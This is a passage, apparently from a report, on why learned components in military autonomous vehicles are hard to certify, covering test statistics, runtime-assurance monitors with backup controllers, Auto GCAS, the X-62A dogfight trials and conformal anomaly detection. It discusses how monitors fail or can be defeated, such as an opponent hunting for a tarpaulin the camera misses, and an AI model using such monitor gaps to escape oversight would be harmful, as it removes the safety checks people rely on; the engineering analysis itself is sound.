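Tests and proofs both need somebody to describe the inputs, and a fielded system will meet some that nobody described. An opponent makes this worse by deliberately looking for such inputs. Suppose trials show that the supply vehicle's camera misses one obstacle in 10,000. That rate is an average over the obstacles found on ordinary terrain. An opponent who captures a vehicle can try thousands of painted tarpaulins in front of its camera and keep the one it fails to detect. If that tarpaulin is stretched across a road, the miss rate there may be close to 100 percent. Robustness proofs cover the worst case, but only for changes up to a stated limit, which an opponent can exceed.

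None of this is unique to learning. Hackers search ordinary programs for inputs that the programmers overlooked, and every military vehicle enters situations that its designers didn't foresee. Much of the difference with autonomous vehicles is that they have no driver. But learning does add a difficulty. Engineers can often read a hand-written program's code to find out how it will handle an unexpected input, and they can program it to reject the input. A standard image classifier with ten categories will assign one of the ten to any image, including a picture of a coil of wire.

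A practical reply is to narrow the operating envelope. The Army could restrict the vehicle to surveyed tracks, in daylight, at one low speed and with a standard load. Fixing these four of the twelve factors would reduce 10¹² combinations to 10⁸, which would take about three years to test at one a second. Reducing the other eight factors to five levels each would leave 390,625 combinations, or four and a half days of testing. A lower speed would also shorten the braking distance, so the vehicle could still stop in time if the camera recognized an obstacle later.

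The Army controls the route, the hours and the speed, but not the dust or the opponent. Restrictions also make the vehicle less useful, since a unit may most need supplies at night. Testing before fielding cannot detect when conditions later move outside the permitted range, for example when a dust storm begins halfway along the track, so restrictions protect the vehicle only if somebody or something notices the change as it happens.

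Some requirements don't mention the environment. "Never command a speed above 25 km/h" applies whatever the camera records, and engineers can verify it in the simple software that passes commands to the motor. The speed limit would still hold in front of the coil of wire, but the vehicle might drive into the wire at 20 km/h.

### How much a clean test record proves

Testers who can't try every condition can draw trials at random and estimate how often the system fails. Suppose that each of *n* independent trials has the same unknown probability *p* of failure. The chance that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95 percent upper bound on *p*, set this chance to 5 percent:

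(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly equal to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence is about 3 percent (more precisely, 2.95). If the true rate were any higher, 100 trials would pass without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. At 99 percent confidence, the bound after *n* trials without a failure is about 4.6/*n*.

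The formula does not include the number of possible conditions, so 30,000 successful trials give the same bound of one failure in 10,000 whether the envelope contains a million combinations or 10¹². The huge counts in the officials' argument therefore do not rule out a statistical claim about average performance. Such a claim is hard to support because testers must draw the trials from the same mix of conditions that the system will meet in use, one trial must not influence another, and the system must not change. Distribution shift violates the first assumption, as does an opponent who hides something under a tarpaulin.

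Even when the assumptions hold, establishing a low failure rate takes a long time. At ten minutes a run, 30,000 runs of the supply vehicle would take 208 days around the clock, or about three weeks with ten vehicles. Establishing a bound of one failure in a million would take 3 million runs, or 57 years with one vehicle. If the vehicle fails along the way and engineers retrain the camera software, the earlier successes were with different software, so strictly the count starts again.

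Long before the Pentagon worried about learning, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded that statistical methods could not quantify the reliability of life-critical software because they would require an impractical amount of testing. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, a common target for catastrophic failures in airliners, the 3/*n* rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

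Butler and Finelli also considered two possible shortcuts. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers remove faults, but these still required excessive testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system fails only if the versions fail together. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, a joint failure would be extremely rare, but Butler and Finelli argued that experiments could not establish independence at such low failure rates.

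*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined reliability growth models, testing, models of a system's structure, and informal arguments from good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining such evidence could support stronger claims than any one kind, but not strong enough to validate ultrahigh dependability. Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an engineer's prior beliefs, helps little. If an engineer initially regards all failure rates as equally plausible and the system then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is only one half for another *t* hours.

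Kalra and Paddock applied similar statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the nonprofit RAND Corporation. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before such cars came into use.

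These results apply to extreme targets, and they don't make software reliability unmeasurable. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, was more optimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The acceptable failure rate depends on what the system is for. One failed delivery in 1,000 might be acceptable for an uncrewed supply vehicle, and 3,000 successful runs would support a claim of that rate. The Army would presumably want a far lower rate for hitting soldiers.

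### Components that change after the test

A component that keeps learning in the field gradually becomes different from the one testers examined. If the component is frozen, the same difficulty arises only when a new version is released, which testers can plan for.

When programmers change one module of ordinary software, engineers can usually trace which other parts depend on it and focus their new tests there. Retraining a learning system may change millions of parameters at once. A camera component that has just learned to recognize coiled wire might have become worse at recognizing logs, and inspecting the new parameters would not make this obvious. Testers therefore have less reason to assume that old test results still apply to the new version.

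A proof also stops applying when the system is retrained, because it covers only one set of parameters, but a computer can redo it. At 116 seconds each, the 186 collision-avoidance problems in the competition take at most six hours, while repeating 30,000 runs of the supply vehicle would take months. So for components small enough to verify, frequent retraining is less of a problem than the officials' argument implies.

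### What is particular to learning

| Premise | Does it apply to ordinary software? | What learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Too many conditions | Yes | Nothing by itself |
| No conclusions about untested points | Only partly, because engineers can often reason from the code | Testers can't read the component's rules, and for cameras the available proofs cover tiny changes |
| An environment that nobody can list | Yes, especially in war | Behavior on unfamiliar inputs is harder to predict |
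| No proof of very low failure rates from sampling | Yes | The same arithmetic, but weaker evidence from other sources |
| Earlier results go out of date | Yes, after updates | Change without a new release if the component learns in the field, and effects that are hard to trace |

The argument depends mostly on the premise about untested points, which also makes the statistical limit more serious. Nobody has shown by testing alone that an airliner's software fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers accept such software partly because they can inspect the code and trace each line to a requirement. Testing a learned camera component has the same statistical limit, and engineers have much less to inspect.

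The original argument also leaves out that developers tend to use learning for tasks whose requirements nobody can express as a condition on the inputs. Better tools are less likely to solve this problem than the others. For the supply vehicle, engineers could verify the speed limit and the braking software before fielding. With enough trials, they could also put a modest bound on how often the camera misses obstacles in conditions like those of the trials. But they could not verify that the camera will recognize every obstacle over 30 cm high in the conditions that the requirement lists.

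## Runtime assurance: a simple monitor and a backup controller

Engineers can verify the supply vehicle's braking software before fielding, but not its camera software. Runtime assurance therefore lets the camera software guide the vehicle only while a simple monitor calculates that the brakes could still stop it in time.

The monitor needs its own way of measuring distance, because if it relied on the camera software, it would miss every obstacle the software missed. Suppose the vehicle also carries a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest solid surface ahead without identifying it.

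### How control passes to the backup

The same sequence repeats many times a second:

1. The untrusted component, here the camera software and the driving software it feeds, proposes a command, such as to continue at the present speed.
2. The monitor uses the measured speed and distance to calculate where the command would take the vehicle, and whether the backup controller could still stop it from there.
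3. If it could, a switch passes the command on unchanged. If not, the switch blocks the command and connects the backup controller.
4. The backup controller brings the vehicle into a state in which it can safely remain.
5. The switch returns control to the untrusted component once a release condition holds.

For a ground vehicle, the state in step 4 is usually standing still. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives alternatives for machines that can't stop, such as a circling path for an airplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. In step 5, if the switch returned control as soon as the danger passed, the vehicle might brake, creep forward and brake again in front of the same log. A latched design prevents this by leaving the backup controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such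 as an operator confirming that the track is clear.

The sequence is the same whether the untrusted component is a neural network, a hand-written program or a person. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change that component. This would remove one of the difficulties with learning systems. The Army could retrain the camera software every month without invalidating the evidence about the monitor, as long as the brakes, the scanner and the limit stayed the same.

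### From factory upgrades to flight control

The design is older than the Pentagon's worry about learning systems. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* and called it the Simplex architecture. They worked at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded center at Carnegie Mellon University, and wanted to help operators of factories and defense systems who kept outdated software because an upgrade might stop everything. In one of their anecdotes, a line manager rejected a process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had shut the process down.

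Critical systems often ran copies of a program on several computers and took a majority vote, but this didn't make upgrades safer. If engineers upgraded one computer out of three, the other two would outvote it, and if they upgraded two, the new software would win the vote even when a bug made its output wrong. Simplex instead let new software run with a trusted alternative ready to take over. The two programs did not have to produce the same outputs, as long as both met the requirements.

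Lui Sha developed the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and restated it in a 2008 paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. His example was a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They run the fast one through verified software that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. The verified software then checks the order in a single pass. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct, whatever faults the fast program contains.

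A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to determine whether it is correct. Sha proposed checking instead whether the command would leave the system in a state that the simple controller could handle. If it would, the command goes through, even if it isn't the best one. He cited the Boeing 777, which has a complex controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one derived from the 747, whose control laws had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the complex controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

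Simplex also avoids Butler and Finelli's objection to writing several versions of a program, because it doesn't require the versions to fail independently. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, summarizes Sha's answer that reliability depends less on how different the versions are than on having one simple, reliable core. The complex program can fail any number of times, provided that the core works and takes over in time.

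Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin developed the original concept of "run time assurance" for advanced flight-control functions, and by 2002 it had a reputation as a key technology. In *Safety Certification Challenges for Future Air Force Systems*, an Air Force Research Laboratory presentation, Hoffman (2009) called exhaustive testing neither feasible nor affordable and proposed relying more on assurance during operation. Hoffman was worried about the growing size and cost of flight software in general, as well as about adaptive control. When Dahm warned a year later that nobody could certify highly adaptive systems, the laboratory was already working on a remedy, though engineers had not invented it for learning systems.

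### What the 2013 study would have left untested

The laboratory then asked university and industry researchers what a general framework would require. They answered in *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013). In the introduction, Clark argued that if engineers could provably bound a system's behavior during operation, it "may be possible to reduce the reliance on comprehensive off-line verification". He would accept components that were not reliable enough, or not verified enough, to meet current certification standards.

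Engineers could field the untrusted component without comprehensive verification, but they would first have to verify the backup controller and the switching system. They would also have to calculate in advance which states the backup could recover from and how long a switch would take. The Department of Defense's 2015 strategy later adopted this shift of effort as Goal 4.

Clark and colleagues also listed five certification problems that earlier work had identified as solvable only at run time: unanticipated interactions between vehicles, unanticipated interactions with the outside world, mission decisions that affect flight safety, untested system modes, and control by autonomous decision-making. A monitor can help with an unanticipated event only if it detects the event as an approach to a limit that engineers did anticipate. If a cow wanders onto the track, the supply vehicle's scanner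 will detect a surface and the monitor will act, even if no engineer planned for cows. But if the track has turned to deep mud, the scanner will detect nothing unusual and the vehicle will sink. The study required the calculated boundary to account for all known ways of failing, which is hard to achieve.

Discussing self-driving cars, Clark wanted a certified algorithm to replace the human monitor and give "absolute guarantees" of safety on city streets. Absolute guarantees are impossible because the algorithm's calculations always depend on a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Eight years later, Hobbs and colleagues wrote more cautiously that a guarantee is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model, and that runtime assurance should add to existing confidence in the untrusted component's safety, not replace it.

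### Safe states and recoverable states

The safe set contains every state that does not break the limit at that moment. For the supply vehicle, a state is a speed, *v*, and a distance, *d*, to the nearest obstacle. If the limit is "do not touch an obstacle", every state with *d* greater than zero is in the safe set.

In 1995, Sha and colleagues compared a safety margin to the distance from the edge of a cliff. For a moving vehicle, distance alone isn't enough to measure the margin. The supply vehicle is in the safe set when it is moving at 10 m/s and is 5 m from a log, since it hasn't touched anything. But if its brakes can slow it by only 5 m/s every second, it will hit the log at about 7 m/s whatever the software does.

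The recoverable set is the smaller set of states from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle in the safe set from then on. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so the recoverable set contains the states for which

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*)

Terms for these sets vary. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger one the constraint set and the smaller one the safe set. The recoverable set depends on both the vehicle and the backup controller. Better brakes would enlarge it, as would a backup controller that could also steer around the obstacle.

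A monitor that waits until the vehicle is about to leave the safe set will act too late, because by then no fallback can prevent the collision. The switch has to happen while the vehicle is still in the recoverable set, and it must allow for the reaction time, *T*, between the moment a switch becomes necessary and the moment the backup takes effect. Clark and colleagues' rule lets the untrusted component continue only if every state it could take the system to within time *T* is in the recoverable set. Otherwise, the switch must begin immediately.

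Engineers can apply the rule in two ways. They can calculate the whole recoverable set before fielding and store it, so that the monitor only has to look up the present state. This works for two variables, such as speed and distance, but soon becomes impractical as more are added. With 100 grid points for each variable, two variables give 10,000 points and six give a trillion. Clark and colleagues reported that users of one such method had mainly applied it to systems with two to four variables. The other way is for the monitor to simulate the backup maneuver from the present state repeatedly during operation, and act when the simulated path comes too close to a limit. This takes much less computation, but the prediction becomes less accurate the longer the maneuver lasts.

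### Braking on a dry track and on ice

Suppose the supply vehicle drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h), which is faster than its requirement of 25 km/h but makes the arithmetic easier. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If the monitor, the switch and the brakes together take 0.2 seconds to respond, the vehicle covers another 2 m first. The monitor must act when the obstacle is 12 m away.

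That figure assumes that the vehicle does not speed up during the 0.2-second delay, but the untrusted component is still in control then and might accelerate. If the motor can add 2 m/s every second, the vehicle will reach 10.4 m/s before the brakes engage, and the distance grows to about 12.9 m. Engineers can calculate this from the motor's power without knowing anything about the camera software, so the method suits a component that nobody can interpret.

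Now suppose there is ice on the track and the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s². Braking takes 20 m instead of 10, so the monitor must act 22 m from the obstacle. If the engineers programmed it for a dry track, it will still act at 12 m. The vehicle will travel 2 m during the delay, brake for the remaining 10 m, and hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. The monitor will have followed its program exactly, but the proof that the vehicle always stops in time holds only for a dry track.

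The engineers could program the monitor to assume ice at all times. The monitor would then stop the vehicle 10 m sooner than necessary on a dry track, and constantly on a winding track with bushes at every bend. Or they could make the vehicle drive more slowly. To stop within 12 m on ice, it would have to stay below about 7.3 m/s, which would reduce its speed by more than a quarter, even in summer. They could also have the system estimate the road's grip during operation, from the temperature or from brief taps on the brakes. That would recover much of the speed, but safety would then depend on the estimate, which engineers would also have to verify.

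### The F-16's ground collision system

The best record for runtime assurance comes from a system in which the untrusted component is a human pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious after a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory article *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes.

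The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain plus a buffer. When the two meet, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. On the F-16, the system uses only this one recovery maneuver. Its developers could verify the maneuver beforehand, and pilots recognize it from their training.

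Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions. One pilot said in a study that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, and they would then lose all its protection. In 1995, researchers had pilots dive toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to learn when an automatic recovery would not annoy them. The resulting rule was that the system should act less than 1.5 seconds before the moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground.

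In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As his instructor shouted at him over the radio for the third time, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force began installing the system on F-16s in September 2014. An undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a more recent count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts come from organizations that developed the system. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths in this kind of accident. The saves can't confirm that percentage, because calculating a miss rate also requires the number of crashes that the system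 failed to prevent. Even if it had prevented 12 crashes out of 12, its miss rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one series of tests by the Air Force and NASA before fielding included 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,600 random trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about one in 530. But testers can also use aerodynamics to predict what will happen in dives between those they have tried, which they can't do for a learned camera component. It therefore makes sense for the maneuver, rather than the learned component, to be the part that must be proven safe.

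Use of the system is spreading. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported plans to fit it to the Super Hornet and the Growler. In December, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the company announced that installation on Israeli aircraft would begin very soon. Taiwan has had more difficulty because its older F-16s have analog flight controls. One of them, which did not have the system, crashed into the sea in January 2026. According to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), the United States released new flight software for testing in July. All these aircraft have human pilots, so the new installations will provide more evidence about the maneuver and the map but none about learned components.

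### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program used it to test AI agents, software that had learned air combat through what the program's manager called "billions" of simulations. The agents first flew the X-62A in late 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these dogfights as the first such tests in the air.

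According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations did not include rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, and the team added these before the live flights. An agent that wins every simulated fight may therefore have learned maneuvers that would break a real aircraft. DARPA (2023) reported that the first flights differed in some ways from the simulated results but had no major problems.

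The agents flew with limits, but the Air Force described a human fallback, safety pilots aboard who could independently disengage the AI. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights. They had not taken control away from an agent in the 21 earlier missions either. Those missions differed, because the pilots switched between agents and the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over time. Even if the missions had been alike and independent, 21 without a takeover would be consistent with a rate of necessary takeovers as high as 13 percent per mission.

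DefenseScoop (2024) quoted an officer who said that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. A safety pilot has hardly any time to notice a mistake at that distance, and an automatic monitor would react faster. The X-62A's record doesn't show that such a monitor could do the pilot's job, only that the Air Force was willing to let learned agents fly dangerous maneuvers once somebody had an independent way to stop them. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the lack of independent control was one reason machine learning was prohibited in the past.

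### What engineers still have to verify

Runtime assurance leaves engineers with less to verify, but every remaining part has to work. They must first show that staying within the limit prevents the harm. To keep the supply vehicle out of ditches, for example, they would need a separate limit and a sensor that can detect holes.

The sensors need separate evidence that they are reliable. If the laser scanner overestimates a distance by a meter, the vehicle stops a meter too late. Auto GCAS depends on satellite navigation and a stored terrain map, and it can't avoid a hill that the map puts in the wrong place. It also takes data from the aircraft's mission computer, according to a former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). He warned against blaming the January crash in Taiwan on the lack of Auto GCAS, since the system could not have acted if that computer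 had failed.

A faulty monitor may also cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation fault that makes Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its own inputs and doesn't act if a part it relies on has failed. That is sensible with a conscious pilot in the cockpit, but an uncrewed vehicle whose scanner has failed should stop, because nobody is there to take over.

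A vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels another meter for every extra tenth of a second of delay, so engineers must establish the longest possible delay, not the average one. The monitor adds to the computer's work and might slow down the programs it protects. Sha listed timeliness as one of three properties to verify. The others were that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, and that the simple controller works correctly despite those faults. If the camera software crashes a processor it shares with the braking software, the vehicle has no backup.

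Last, engineers must verify the fallback together with any others. Suppose one monitor keeps a drone out of a forbidden area and another keeps it from hitting the ground. If both act at once, the climb that avoids the ground might carry the drone across the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, even though this may break the other limit. Engineers could build one system that handles both limits together, but this costs more and takes longer.

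### Where the method fails

Runtime assurance needs a fallback that is safe wherever the vehicle might be. Stopping is safe for the supply vehicle on an empty track, but not during a river crossing or under artillery fire. An aircraft has the same problem when it flies too slowly to climb, so Auto GCAS does not act below a certain speed. When every available action is dangerous, choosing one requires comparing the dangers, which a simple switch can't do.

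The method also needs a limit that a computer can check, such as one on speed, altitude or distance, which are easy to measure. "Do not enter a village where people are fleeing" is a reasonable order for the supply vehicle, but it cannot be written as a formula in speeds and distances. Engineers could not verify the camera software for the same reason. A monitor avoids this problem only if some measurable quantity can stand in for what people care about, as the distance to a solid surface stands in for the presence of an obstacle.

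Misperception is the most serious problem for learned components because they are so often used for perception. Auto GCAS has an advantage because surveyors can map the ground in advance, whereas the supply vehicle has to detect obstacles as it drives. Much of the laser's light will pass between the strands of a coil of wire, so the scanner might miss it. The monitor would then correctly calculate that the vehicle could stop before the next solid surface, and let it drive into the wire. A learned monitor might detect the wire, but then engineers would have another learned component to verify.

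Even a monitor that never fails ensures only safety. *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification*, on the Pentagon's research website Defense Innovation Marketplace, says certification will also have to prove competence at mission tasks. If the scanner registers a cloud of dust as a wall, the vehicle will stop until the dust settles. The company waiting for its supplies will get no warning of the delay, because the monitor calculates only whether the vehicle can stop, not whether it is likely to arrive.

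## Assurance that continues after fielding: DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

A monitor that calculates stopping distances can't detect when the dust in front of the supply vehicle's camera is thicker than any in its training photographs. The results of the camera trials may no longer apply in that dust. DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy on August 16 as a research program on how to keep checking such evidence after a system enters service. The program's web page, *Assured Autonomy*, gives the goal as "continual assurance". Developers would provide provisional assurance of safety and correct function at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate that assurance in operation as the system and its surroundings changed.

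Sandeep Neema, the program manager, explained that existing assurance relied on design standards and testing, and assumed that systems, "once deployed, do not learn and evolve". The announcement also made Kalra and Paddock's point that demonstrating safety by physical trials alone could take decades. Simulation could reduce the number of trials but gave little confidence about rare and serious events. DARPA explicitly cited both the limits of testing and human-machine teaming as motives for the program, the latter because machines that nobody could rely on needed close supervision, which was itself difficult.

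Neema's reason doesn't fit the program's best-documented experiment very well. Boeing supplied a neural network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on a runway's centerline. Its engineers trained the network beforehand, and it did not keep learning as the aircraft taxied. The experiments mostly concerned distribution shift, in the form of different light, weather and runway markings.

### An assurance case with live evidence

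An assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, is normally complete before the system enters service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the conventional view that if engineers have to change the argument during operation, it was invalid from the start. In a dynamic assurance case, engineers expect some assumptions to fail occasionally. They state those assumptions in a form a computer can check during operation, and prepare a response to each failure.

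An invented case for the supply vehicle might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence before fielding | Live evidence | Response if the live evidence fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command exceeds 25 km/h | Proof from the code | Check that the approved software is installed | Do not start |
| The brakes slow the vehicle by at least 5 m/s every second | Trials on dry and wet tracks | Slowing measured during brief taps on the brakes | Lower the speed limit |
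| The camera software misses few obstacles | Trials in the listed conditions | Comparison of current images with those from the trials | Slow down or stop, and call the operator |
| The laser scanner measures distance correctly | Bench tests | Self-test, and comparison with the distance driven | Stop |

Only the first claim is nearly independent of the surroundings. If dust makes the images unlike those from the trials, the third claim loses its support, and so does the argument for driving at full speed. The vehicle then has to switch to a slower mode that the other claims can justify on their own. Engineers must have made the safety argument for that mode in advance, because there is no time to write one when a collision is imminent.

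Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, divided the updating into two parts. During a mission, the system updates a number that its software can act on, such as the probability that the aircraft is within its limits. Between missions, engineers revise the written argument, because its purpose is to convince people. After a dusty delivery, they might add desert photographs to the training data, remove heavy dust from the operating envelope, or correct an overly optimistic claim.

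Each cause of an accident may need its own evidence, gathered during operation. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyzes the risk that an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility, will run off the side. Two of the many possible causes are runway markings that the camera can't see and a controller that steers away from the centerline for no reason. A check on the images might detect the first cause, but it would not detect a faulty controller when the markings are clear.

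Withdrawing a claim on live evidence can also be much faster than establishing one. A single blacked-out image is enough reason to stop relying on the camera, but 200 deliveries without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5 percent, by the 3/*n* rule.

### How conformal anomaly detection works

The third claim in the table requires a measure of how much a new image differs from earlier ones. A team at Vanderbilt University used conformal anomaly detection, which turns a strangeness score into a number with a known false alarm rate. In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues described two ways to compute the score. One uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. It learns from the training images, so it tends to rebuild similar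 images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the total squared difference between the original and rebuilt images. The other method trains a network to map familiar images to points near a common center and uses the distance from that center as the score.

A score means little until engineers know what ordinary images score. They therefore collect a calibration set of images from the intended conditions and keep it out of the training data. (An autoencoder rebuilds its own training images unusually well, so any new image would seem strange by comparison.) They score each calibration image once, before fielding. In operation, the monitor scores each new image and calculates its *p*-value:

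*p* = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (number of calibration images + 1)

If 9 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, then *p* = (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. If 499 did, *p* would be 0.5 and the image would be ordinary. The engineers might set the monitor to raise an alarm whenever *p* is 0.01 or less.

If the new image comes from the same mix of conditions as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The alarm sounds only if the score is among the ten highest, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 percent, or less if some scores are tied. The 1 percent figure is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. For one particular set of 999 images, the true rate will usually be between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent.

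The guarantee doesn't cover the miss rate in new conditions, and it holds even when the score is a poor measure of strangeness. A monitor that assigned scores at random would still have a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but it would miss 99 percent of unfamiliar images. The real miss rate depends on how high unfamiliar images score, which engineers can measure only with the unfamiliar images they have thought to collect.

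Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reported such a measurement on airport images from Boeing. The training set had 23,403 images and the calibration set 5,841, all of airplanes or ground vehicles. The test set had 3,249 images of these familiar kinds and 1,135 images of people, which served as the unknown class. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, was about 0.85. A randomly chosen image of a person therefore scored as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar image about 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

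A small object, such as a coil of wire covering 1 percent of the picture, may hardly change the score because the autoencoder may rebuild the other 99 percent well. Autoencoders also blur fine details in familiar images, which raises the score even when the image contains nothing new. Koutsoukos therefore gave more weight to the parts of the image that most affected the learned component's output. This helps when the output depends on the right parts of the image. If the wire barely affects the output of the supply vehicle's camera software, however, it may barely affect the weighted score either.

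### From single images to a stream

Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble in a stream of images. At 20 images a second, a rate of 1 percent means a false alarm every five seconds on average, or 360 in a half-hour delivery. Karsai and colleagues therefore looked for runs of small *p*-values. Their test multiplies a running total by a factor for each *p*-value. A simple version of the factor is 0.5/√*p*, which equals 5 when *p* is 0.01 and about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5. Three images in a row with *p* = 0.01 would multiply the total by 125, while three ordinary images would reduce it. If the *p*-values are independent and the images are like the calibration set, the factor averages 1, so a total that starts at 1 has at most a 1 percent chance of being over 100 at any given moment. (The full test averages over a family of such factors. The Vanderbilt team also left out the two added ones in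 the formula for *p*, so an image stranger than every calibration image has *p* = 0 and makes the total infinite.)

Consecutive images are not independent, because a camera records nearly the same scene twenty times a second. One harmless but unusual bush could therefore produce a long run of small *p*-values. Karsai and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first uses only a short window of images and assumes that they differ mainly by random noise, though the team acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee independence. The second uses the autoencoder to generate several variations of each image and tests those. The team treated the resulting *p*-values as independent, which is doubtful because all the variations come from one image. If that image is hard to rebuild, several of the values will probably be small.

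So the guarantee for a single image doesn't automatically apply to the stream, and engineers have to measure the false alarm rate of the complete detector. The Vanderbilt team measured it in a driving simulator, with a system that brakes for a stopped car. They trained its camera network on 8,160 images with little or no rain, then made the rain heavier. They reported few false alarms and short delays before the detector responded. The rain changed the images but not the grip of the tires, so the experiment tested the detector rather than the safety of driving in rain.

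### The faults in Boeing's taxiing network

Boeing's network, TaxiNet, uses images from a camera on the aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline and how far its heading is off. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft. Asaadi and colleagues reported that their version had about 100 layers and more than two million parameters.

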